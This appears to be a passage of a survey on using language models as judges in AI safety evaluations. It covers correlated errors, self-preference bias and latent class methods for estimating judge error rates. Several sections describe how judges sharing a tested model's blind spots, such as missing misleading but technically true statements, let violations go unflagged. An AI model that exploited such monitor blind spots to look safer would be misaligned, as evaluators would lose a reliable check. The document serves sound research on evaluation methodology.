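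Nakamura, Tan and Yean suggest reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous under a good codebook. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are clear violations and reviewers could defensibly label another 80 either way, the violation rate is between 5% and 13%. They use disagreement between models to help find the ambiguous texts, and check a random sample by hand. In its basic form, the method assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that everyone makes.

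### When more than one answer is defensible

Researchers who replace human labels with a panel of models still have to choose whose judgement to use as the reference. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about responses from GPT-4o-mini. The English responses included 300 about advice and decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 about more obvious dangers such as violence and crime.

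| Question | Alpha between judges, advice and decisions | Alpha between judges, violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Pairs of judges gave the same answer on the safety of advice 74% of the time, but their agreement, as measured by alpha, was no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were much more lenient.

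Both positions are defensible, since the question was only whether the response was safe. The study had no human labels, and they would have settled the matter only if someone had first decided whether giving the advice at all counts as unsafe. Other inconsistencies looked more like carelessness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled one English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings.

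A single annotator may also think two answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this "rating indeterminacy" and show that forcing people to choose one answer can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong judge model.

Suppose half of the annotators think a comment is definitely not toxic, and the other half think either answer is reasonable but choose "not toxic" if forced to pick, so every human label is "not toxic". One judge produces the same mix of ratings over repeated runs, but picks "toxic" whenever it rates both answers as reasonable, so it matches only half of the human labels. A second judge never rates "toxic" as reasonable and matches all of them. The second judge gets a perfect score, although the first judge's ratings reflect the annotators' views. The first would also be more useful to a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic.

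Guerdan and colleagues prove that when annotators must pick one answer, their choices reveal the full range of answers they find reasonable only if the instructions specify how to choose when more than one applies. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of views fit the same labels.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by standard agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing all the answers people considered reasonable with all those the models marked as reasonable. These results are partly simulated because the existing datasets recorded only the one answer each person was made to choose, and the researchers tried a range of assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how large the problem could be, and the real figure depends on how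 annotators handle borderline cases.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option where possible, with clear instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, annotators can mark every answer they find reasonable. In their experiments, evaluators who already had forced-choice labels could get most of the benefit by collecting both a forced choice and all reasonable answers for about 100 items. However, a "maybe" option would not reveal a 60–40 moral split in which everyone is certain, so an evaluator who wants to detect one also needs to keep each annotator's label.

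## How do errors shared by the judge and the tested models bias safety scores?

Once an evaluator has chosen a reference, such as a written policy, a safety score is a count of labels. If the judge misses more of one model's violations than of another's, the first model looks safer than it is. Labelling mistakes would do limited harm if they affected every tested model equally.

### From labels to a violation rate

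The judge's flags include the violations it catches and the acceptable conduct it flags by mistake. If π is the base rate, then

observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose Model A and Model B each break the policy in 20% of cases, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable responses from either model. The judge catches 90% of Model A's violations. It catches only 60% of Model B's, because Model B often misleads users with statements that are technically true, and neither Model B nor the judge treats that as deception. The observed rates are

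- Model A: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%;
- Model B: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16%.

Model B looks clearly safer, although both models break the policy equally often. Even if Model B broke it in 30% of cases, its score would be 21.5%, still slightly better than Model A's.

If the judge were better than chance and had the same error rates for every model, it would rank the models correctly, though their scores could still be wrong. The difference between two models' observed rates would equal the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For example, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7 points.

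A judge can be more accurate than a human annotator and still bias the comparison between models. Suppose an annotator catches 70% of each model's violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses. The annotator labels 90% of responses correctly, and the judge 91%. The annotator's labels give a violation rate of 18% for both models, which is slightly too low but correctly shows a tie. The annotator gives the better comparison because the annotator's mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the response.

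### When the labels are fixed in advance

Errors shared by the judge and the tested models can bias safety scores even when the labels are fixed, as in MACHIAVELLI. Every tested model is scored against the same labels, but its choice of actions determines which labelling mistakes affect its score.

Suppose each of 100 scenes offers one harmful action, and the labelling model flags 80 of these actions and misses 20. Three tested models each take the harmful action in 20 scenes:

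| How the tested model chooses | Flagged harmful actions taken | Missed harmful actions taken | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its choices are unrelated to the labels | 16 | 4 | 16% |
| It partly shares the labelling model's view | 8 | 12 | 8% |
| It fully shares the labelling model's view | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Shared errors also bias safety scores when the labelling model is too strict. If it wrongly flags an acceptable action, a tested model that makes the same error avoids the action and is not penalised. A tested model that correctly classifies the action as acceptable may take it, and the benchmark counts a violation.

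This effect is possible, but no published study appears to have measured it on ethical labels. The argument also assumes that models avoid the actions they would label as wrong, which they may not do when a game rewards those actions. The bias could then reverse. A model that stole openly to win points would look worse than an equally harmful model whose violations were too subtle for the labelling model to detect.

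### How often do models make the same mistakes?

The best evidence on shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models. Most of its data are answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to ethics.

On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

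Random choice is a low standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might well choose the same ones. The study has no human comparison on these questions. For scoring, though, it matters more that the errors overlap than why they do.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. This is the fixed-label arrangement with knowledge questions instead of ethical ones. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially models related to it, and underestimated the accuracy of more accurate models.

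Suppose the model that supplies the answer key is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, and 58 of those are among the 80, so both models are wrong on 18 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the weaker model gets credit for about 11 wrong answers, loses credit for two correct ones, and scores 69 instead of 60. A stronger model is right on 90 questions, including all of the 80. At the same 60% rate, it gets credit for six wrong answers but loses credit for ten correct ones, so it scores 86 instead of 90. An ethical labelling model could similarly lower the score of a tested model whose moral judgement was better than its own.

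With yes-or-no labels, two labellers who are both wrong about an item always give it the same label, so the 60% figure has no direct equivalent. The relevant question is whether they make mistakes on the same items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a similarity measure that can capture this. For yes-or-no labels, its simplest version works like kappa, except that it calculates chance agreement from how often each model is right instead of how often it flags an item.

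Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy, similarity and marks still correlated at 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

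Models also show some overlap in where they depart from human judgments on moral questions. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the three leading models each matched the human majority on about 89% of items, and pairs of these models agreed with each other on 91.2%. If they had departed from the majority independently, they would have agreed on only about 80%. The published figures imply that two leading models both departed from the majority on about seven items in 100, compared with about one if their departures were independent. The simple similarity measure above gives this overlap a score of about 0.56. But the majority came from only three people, so the models may have been right on some of the items where they both departed from it.

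These overlaps make it harder to solve the problem by choosing a judge from a different developer, or by using several judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine judges was 0.39, so their votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, from ten judges to about 3.5, and found that belonging to the same model family did not simply explain the shared errors. Neither result concerns ethical labels.

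### Favouritism

A judge may also favour a text because its own model, or a related one, wrote it, which researchers call self-preference. With shared error, the judge would make the same mistake whoever had written the text. Either can make the judge's own model look safer, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the cause. Replacing the judge with an unrelated model should remove self-preference, but the shared error will remain if the new judge has the same blind spot.

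Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favouritism from other reasons a judge might vote for its own worse answer. They took questions on which a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. A judge that favours itself should be more likely to vote for its own answer than for the replacement.

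On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for other models' wrong answers. Across the experiments, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods had measured as self-preference. This is only partly reassuring for safety scores, because a judge that is easily misled on the questions it gets wrong will tend to help any model that fails on the same questions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise found that judges' unjustified preference for their own answers persisted particularly on tasks where they performed poorly.

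A judge may also prefer its own outputs because they really are better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, developed a statistical method to allow for this, using human ratings as the measure of quality. In simplified form, the model is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error.

Leniency is how generously this judge scores all models, and β is how closely its scores follow human scores. Self-preference, γ, is the extra credit the judge gives its own text when people rate the quality as equal. In the researchers' example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so the judge scores a text of quality 0.5 at 0.65 if it wrote the text and 0.40 if another model did.

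Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three trained people rating each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. The effects were small, but so were the differences between the best models. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the measured self-preference.

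The method separates self-preference from quality, but not from shared error. If a judge can't recognise a flaw that its own model tends to produce, people will mark the text down and the judge won't, which raises γ even if authorship has no effect on the judge's score. Noisy human ratings also miss some real differences in quality, and a strong model's γ may include those differences. Agreement between the raters was low on average (an alpha of 0.28), although they often gave identical scores. The researchers also left out potentially harmful prompts, so these estimates don't show how the judges would score dangerous conduct.

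Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured something closer to the quantity in the two-model example. For requirements that an output had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If we treat a failed requirement as a violation, their measure is a ratio of miss rates. In the example, it would be 40% for Model B divided by 10% for Model A, or 4.

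On programming tasks, where software tests determined the right answer, GPT-5 was the most accurate of 12 judges, at 97%. Its errors were also the most lopsided, since it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed programs as those of unrelated models. High average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge treats all tested models alike. The ratio may reflect shared error as well as favouritism, because a model that overlooks a bug when writing a program may overlook it again when judging.

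On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which was harsher on its own failures. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. HealthBench has no objective answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. This method can't reveal mistakes that most of the five share. In a separate test of instruction-following, where the correct verdicts were known, a majority vote of judges reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

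Judges may favour models from their own family partly because those models' text is familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges gave extra support to models from their own family, and that this support fell by 61% after controlling for how predictable each text was to the judge. If judges reward predictable text, they may also favour unrelated models that write in a similar way.

### Measurements on moral and safety labels

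A few recent studies test for these biases on labels closer to ethics. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots. One question was whether the state should accept a death-row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments. Two people with relevant expertise labelled the responses according to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and models from the same four families then judged the same responses.

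The published counts and F1 scores are enough to calculate the share of each chatbot's violations that each judge caught. The table uses the study's simplest prompt and leaves out responses that people considered borderline. It also omits the judge from the Fanar family, Qatar's national AI project, because that judge declined to assess many responses.

| Tested chatbot | Violation rate, human labels | Caught by GPT-4o-mini | Caught by Grok 4.1 Fast | Caught by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
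|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Grok | 48% | 89% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini | 42% | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| Fanar | 20% | 80% | 57% | 73% |

In the figures above, each of the three judges caught at least as large a share of its own family's violations as of the other chatbots' violations combined. For these judges, the figures therefore don't support Raad and colleagues' suggestion that models have a limited ability to detect their own violations. Raad and colleagues suggest this because models' F1 scores tended to be slightly lower on their own outputs.

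All three judges caught a smaller share of violations from Fanar than from any other chatbot, which was enough to change its ranking against ChatGPT. By the human labels, Fanar violated human rights principles more often than ChatGPT (20% against 13%). The Grok judge put Fanar at 15% and ChatGPT at 17%, and the GPT judge also put Fanar slightly below ChatGPT. Fanar's violations may have been more hedged, since people labelled more of its responses as borderline than any other chatbot's. The comparison includes only 95 Fanar violations, and the two annotators also wrote the questions, so other reviewers might find a different pattern.

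The study also shows how easily an evaluator could mistake ordinary errors for favouritism. The Grok judge put Grok's violation rate at 39%, below the 48% from human labels, which looks like leniency towards its own family. But the observed-rate formula also gives 39% when we use the judge's average error rates across all four chatbots. Grok committed so many violations that the judge's misses outnumbered its false alarms. The GPT judge appears to have the opposite bias, as it put ChatGPT's violation rate at 23%, compared with 13% from human labels. ChatGPT's violations were rare, so false alarms outnumbered misses. With that judge's average error rates, the formula gives 22%, so ordinary errors could explain most of the difference.

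Afrasyab (2026) found clearer signs of same-provider leniency in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*. Four models responded to 50 medical conversations in which part of the user's last message was missing. A response was safe if it acknowledged the gap or asked a question, and a violation if it gave a confident answer anyway. The same four models then judged all the responses.

GPT-5.5's violation rate was 14% when it judged itself and 30% on average when the other three models judged it. Some of this 16-point gap was general leniency, because GPT-5.5 also scored the other models about 5 points more favourably than the other judges did. Subtracting that leaves about 11 points of extra leniency towards itself. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4 for Grok 4.3 and −2 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 ranked second safest of the four when it was the only judge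 and third when all four models judged. Leaving out any one judge did not change the four-judge ranking.

The sample is small, and although the overall pattern across the four models was statistically significant (p = 0.04), GPT-5.5's result alone was not. Because each provider supplied only one judge and one tested model, the study can't distinguish bias toward a provider from a shared standard for an adequate answer.

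Afrasyab compared four model judges with clinicians on 50 responses. The judges approved between 66% and 84%, while one independent clinician approved 52% and another approved 70%. All four judges approved 31 responses, and the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these. The clinicians also disagreed with each other, so not every rejection points to a clear mistake by the judges. But an evaluator who relied on agreement between models would miss any real violations among the rejected responses, and swapping judges would not fix this.

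Other evidence is mixed. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, a Gemini judge gave its own outputs an average score of 4.14, while judges from two other developers gave them 3.16. But the Gemini judge was much more lenient in general. It flagged 9.7% of responses in crisis conversations as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%, so the raw difference in scores probably overstates any favouritism.

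*DistressBench* (2026), which also concerns people in crisis, tested whether judges favour models from their own developer's family. To control for each judge's leniency, it removed the judge from the panel and compared the change in scores for models from that family with the change for unrelated models. It found no advantage for the judge's own family.

*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested whether models follow written rules, including the published specifications of OpenAI and Anthropic. The main judge was a Claude model, and judges from Google and OpenAI re-scored some of the responses. One model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by as much as 0.22 between judges, but the ranking barely changed and the Claude judge did not clearly favour Claude models. In *EUDAIMONIA*, changing the judge likewise altered the violation rates much more than the ranking.

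These stable rankings are good evidence against favouritism by a single judge but weaker evidence against shared error, because neither *DistressBench* nor Rhodes and Singer's re-scoring compared the verdicts with human labels. If all the judges missed the same kind of violation, switching judges would not change the ranking.

### When the outputs differ from the validation sample

A judge that has done well when compared with people may still do badly on other kinds of output. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined safety judges under adversarial testing, in which testers try to get harmful responses from a model. Developers usually validate these judges on ordinary test sets, where the judges agree closely with people. The study collected human labels for more than 6,400 outputs (it gives the total as both 6,442 and 6,642) and compared those labels with the verdicts of four published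 judges.

On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the output. In one test condition, a judge correctly labelled 45% of a Llama model's outputs and 58% of a Gemma model's.

These figures are lower than a judge's accuracy across a whole evaluation would be, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved effort but left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to label correctly, and the harmless outputs that remained had all misled at least one judge. The results therefore show that judges are unreliable on difficult outputs, but not that they perform at chance overall.

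The judges also tended to mislabel the same outputs. Three of the four were each 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that the other three had all mislabelled. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong when checked against the human labels.

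## Can error rates be estimated when no label is certain?

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labels exposed mistakes that almost all the judges shared. Evaluators often have no labels they can trust that much. They may have verdicts from several judges and a few annotators, all of whom make mistakes.

A latent class model can sometimes estimate error rates from uncertain labels alone. It treats the true label as unobserved and infers it, along with each labeller's sensitivity and specificity, from the pattern of agreement among labellers. Dawid and Skene published the standard version in 1979. Medical researchers use similar models to evaluate diagnostic tests when no test is perfect.

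### Three labellers and seven unknowns

Suppose three labellers mark the same actions as violations (1) or acceptable (0). Write π for the base rate, s for a labeller's sensitivity and c for a labeller's specificity. If errors are conditionally independent, the probability that labellers 1 and 2 flag an action and labeller 3 doesn't is

P(1, 1, 0) = π × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × c₃.

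The part before the plus sign covers violations that labeller 3 missed, and the part after it covers acceptable actions that labellers 1 and 2 wrongly flagged. The other patterns have similar formulas. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the patterns observed on every action, and fitting the model means finding the values that maximise it.

Yes-or-no labels from three labellers can form eight patterns. The patterns' frequencies add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. There are seven unknowns: the base rate and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Two labellers would give only three free frequencies for five unknowns, so many different sets of error rates would fit equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if only one set of values could have produced the observed frequencies.

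Even with three labellers, every solution has a mirror image in which "violation" and "acceptable" swap places. A base rate of 20% becomes 80%, and a labeller with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity becomes one with 10% sensitivity and 20% specificity. Both solutions predict the same labels. To choose between them, we have to assume that labellers flag violations more often than they flag acceptable actions.

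To fit the model, Dawid and Skene's procedure starts with a rough probability that each action is a violation, such as the share of labellers who flagged it. It treats those probabilities as correct and calculates the base rate and each labeller's error rates. It then uses the error rates to revise the probability for each action, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the current estimates are a base rate of 20% and, for all three labellers, 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If two of the three flag an action, the formula gives 0.0256 for a violation and 0.0072 for an acceptable action, so the revised probability of a violation is 78%. If only one flags it, the probability is 9%. When the estimates differ between labellers, the formula gives more weight to the more accurate labellers.

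### Two labellers and two populations

Hui and Walter found in 1980 that two labellers can be enough to estimate error rates if they label two populations with different base rates. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, write out the equations and apply them to machine learning classifiers. Two labellers produce four patterns of labels in each population, which gives three free frequencies per population and six in total. There are also six unknowns: two base rates, two sensitivities and two specificities.

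The count works only because the design assumes that the labellers' errors are independent given the true label, and that each labeller is equally accurate in both populations. The second assumption can fail if an evaluator uses the outputs of two tested models as the populations, because the judge may share one model's blind spots and catch fewer of its violations.

Say Model A breaks the policy in 10% of cases and Model B in 30%. A judge catches 90% of Model A's violations but only 60% of Model B's, and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs from either model. A person catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs, whichever model wrote them. Solving the six equations gives:

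| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's violation rate | 10% | 19% |
| Model B's violation rate | 30% | 37% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% for A, 60% for B | 50% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Person's sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Person's specificity | 90% | 98% |

The estimated error rate for Model A is nearly double the true rate, and Model B's estimated rate is twice Model A's, when its true rate is three times as high. All the estimates are plausible and reproduce the observed frequencies exactly. Slote and Lee suggest checking conditional independence with a goodness-of-fit test, but that test can't work in this design because six unknowns can be chosen to fit six frequencies exactly. Sometimes the equations have no valid solution, which does show that an assumption has failed.

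Other ways of forming two populations have a similar problem. Slote and Lee propose splitting a single dataset by statistical clustering when no natural populations exist. An evaluator could also compare one model's outputs under ordinary and adversarial prompts, since the base rates would differ. But a judge that does well on ordinary outputs can do much worse on adversarial ones, so its accuracy would probably differ too.

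### When the judges miss the same violations

Conditional independence can also fail unnoticed. Suppose that 30 of 100 actions are violations. Three model judges all miss the same 10 violations and make no other mistakes. A person labels all 100 actions correctly.

| Actions | Each judge's label | Person's label | True label | Label inferred by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | violation | violation | violation | violation |
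| 10 | acceptable | violation | violation | acceptable |
| 70 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |

A latent class model that assumes independent errors estimates that there are 20 violations and that the judges make no mistakes. It also estimates that the person wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 acceptable actions, a specificity of 0.875. An evaluator who trusted this result would report that the judges label 100% of actions correctly and the person 90%, when in fact the judges label 90% correctly and the person 100%.

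The wrong estimates fit the labels perfectly, even though four labellers give 15 free frequencies to match and the model has only nine unknowns. The correct error rates would fit badly under the model's assumption that the judges err independently. If each judge independently caught two thirds of 30 violations, we would expect them to disagree on about 20, but in these labels they never disagree. Under that assumption, their unanimity counts as evidence of accuracy because the model includes no other explanation for it.

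Adding enough people who catch all 30 violations corrects the result. With two such people and three judges, the best fit still has 20 violations. With a third person it has 30, but adding two more judges with the same blind spot brings it back to 20, because the model counts each copy of a mistake as separate evidence.

Shared mistakes also affect comparisons between models and people. Skorski and Landowska ranked both against labels inferred from agreement, so a mistake that many labellers shared could count in favour of everyone who made it.

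### How often this assumption fails

Models often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found for knowledge questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* shows how much these shared mistakes can damage a panel's verdicts. Its nine judges, drawn from seven model families, were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and their answers were compared with the majority label of 100 people.

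If the judges had made errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Labels from Dawid–Skene were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote.

Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, so the panel was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Keeping only the best judge from each family had the same effect, perhaps because the best judges tend to fail on the same difficult items. Some of those items may have no clear answer, since the reference label is only the majority's choice. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

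Human annotators are not independent either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human labels on these datasets are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That is about twice the figure for the models, but the human labels still violate Dawid–Skene's independence assumption.

Judges that work differently might be more independent of each other. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Ordinary language model judges reason before they answer. Both kinds scored essays, dialogues, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics.

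The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales and checked how three language model judges had scored the same items. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The expected rates allow for each judge's general tendency to give a particular wrong score.

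Part of this overlap may come from the human labels. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so some of these "errors" may be defensible scores. The Decider's training data also included some labels from an OpenAI model related to one of the three judges. Neither *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* nor this rubric study used ethical labels, but they give no reason to assume that judges of ethics would be independent.

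### Adding dependence to the model

Letting the latent class model estimate how labellers' errors depend on each other adds unknowns quickly. The table shows how many there are when every pair of labellers can have its own correlation among violations and another among acceptable actions.

| Labellers | Free frequencies | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with all pairwise correlations |
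|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With three or four labellers, the frequencies can't determine all the correlations, so the result depends partly on the researcher's prior assumptions about those correlations. With five or more, there are enough frequencies, but that alone doesn't guarantee a single solution.

*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of this kind on simulated medical tests. The multivariate probit model includes all the pairwise correlations between tests. The latent trait model is simpler and assumes that one hidden characteristic of each case affects all the tests. In a safety evaluation, that characteristic might be how subtle a violation is.

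The multivariate probit model performed best overall. The latent trait model did acceptably on data that matched its assumption, but when correlations varied a lot between pairs of tests, it sometimes did worse than the model that assumed independence. That model did badly on most data with dependent errors. The simulations somewhat favour the multivariate probit model, because Cerullo and colleagues used it to generate the data with varied correlations.

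Errors can also be negatively correlated. Subtil and colleagues give the example of medical tests that detect different groups of patients. Similarly, one safety judge might catch lies and miss physical dangers, while another does the reverse. A latent trait model that allows only positive correlations could not represent these judges' errors.

The greater difficulty is that we may not be able to tell from the labels which kind of dependence is present. Subtil and colleagues report Albert and Dodd's finding that models with different dependence structures can fit equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. In the extreme case of the 100 actions, a model with 30 violations and three perfectly correlated judges fits the labels perfectly, and so does the model with 20 violations and independent errors. Collecting thousands more actions with the same pattern of labels wouldn't help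 us choose between the two models.

### Asking the same judge repeatedly

Some evaluators ask one judge about each output several times and combine the answers. If repeated answers were independent, three per output would be enough to estimate the base rate and the judge's error rates. But the judge will often repeat its own mistakes.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgements from seven models on whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, with ten judgements per answer. The earlier formula for the value of correlated votes also applies to repeated judgements. If two judgements of the same item have a correlation of 0.8, ten judgements are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 1.25. On the balanced half of the benchmark, ten judgements were worth between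 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

The usual latent class model does not account for this correlation, so when a judge nearly always gives the same answer ten times, the model wrongly treats that consistency as accuracy. Zhang and Martinez tried it in 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, never contained the rate calculated from human labels. It also underestimated the judge's total error in every case.

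Their alternative is a beta-binomial model, in which every item has its own probability of being accepted. These probabilities follow one curve for correct answers and another for wrong ones, and each curve can be bell-shaped, skewed or U-shaped. A single extra parameter measures the correlation between repeated judgements. Estimating it requires five judgements per item instead of three, because four can leave two possible solutions.

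On the balanced dataset, the new 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the true value in 19 of 21 cases, partly because they were very wide, averaging 53 percentage points. In simulations where the two true error rates summed to 0.25, the model underestimated that sum by about 0.10 when the correlation was 0.75 and by about 0.19 when it was 0.90. Many of the real judges had correlations in this range.

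The model also needs a judge that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Without a reference answer, all seven judges failed this condition on the harder dataset, and the model then tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Judges of ethical conduct usually have no reference answer, although a written policy may partly take the place of one.

The beta-binomial model can't tell which items the judge gets wrong every time. If a judge calls a misleading answer acceptable ten times out of ten, its labels look just like those for a clearly acceptable answer. The model can estimate how many such mistakes there are, but only by relying on the assumed curves.

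### Separating quality from shared bias

Several judges may all give higher scores to long or confident text. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate such shared biases from the quality the judges are meant to assess. Their method divides the correlations between judges' scores into direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. It then treats the strongest factor as true quality and the others as biases.

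Across 12 datasets, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote, with the largest reduction on ratings of chatbot answers. One version of CARE beat every older method on five of six classification and preference datasets, including one of toxic comments. The exception was PKU-SAFER, a dataset of safety preferences, where CARE was right 73.1% of the time and an older method, MACE, was right 73.5% of the time.

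The same table gives further evidence against relying on Dawid–Skene for judges. On PKU-SAFER it was right only 54.8% of the time, while majority vote was right 69.8% of the time. The judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges might give different results.

CARE can correct a shared bias only if true quality influences the scores more than the bias does. If the judges' strongest common tendency is to excuse misleading but technically true statements, the method will treat that tendency as part of quality. In the example of 100 actions, all three judges flag the same 20 violations and leave the same 80 actions unflagged, so their scores contain no separate factor for the 10 violations they missed. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the right factor when the usual assumption is doubtful. Those ratings would have to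 cover the kind of violation the judges overlook.

### Contradictions between judges

A more modest approach uses disagreements between judges to detect poor performance without estimating error rates. If two judges disagree about an action that has one correct label, they can't both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, bases a test on this fact. The evaluator sets a minimum standard for the judges and checks whether any possible set of correct labels would allow all of them to meet it. If none would, at least one judge is below the standard.

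The 100 actions would set off this alarm if the standard were 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for every labeller. If three or more of the 10 disputed actions are violations, the judges' sensitivity is at most 20/23, or 87%. If two or fewer are violations, the person's specificity is at most 70/78, just under 90%. These figures would be even lower if everyone had mislabelled some of the other actions.

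The alarm requires no assumption about independence and gives no false positives, provided each action has a correct label. Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates it on 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, using verdicts from GPT-4 and a group of researchers. The two sets of verdicts differed enough to prove that GPT-4 or the group, or both, was right less than half the time on some type of verdict.

However, the alarm doesn't identify which labeller is at fault. It doesn't go off when labellers make the same mistakes, so without the person, the three judges in the example would pass any standard. On a contested ethical question, the alarm may also go off because no single correct label exists. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that the test may be at fault rather than the judges.

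### Bounds instead of a single figure

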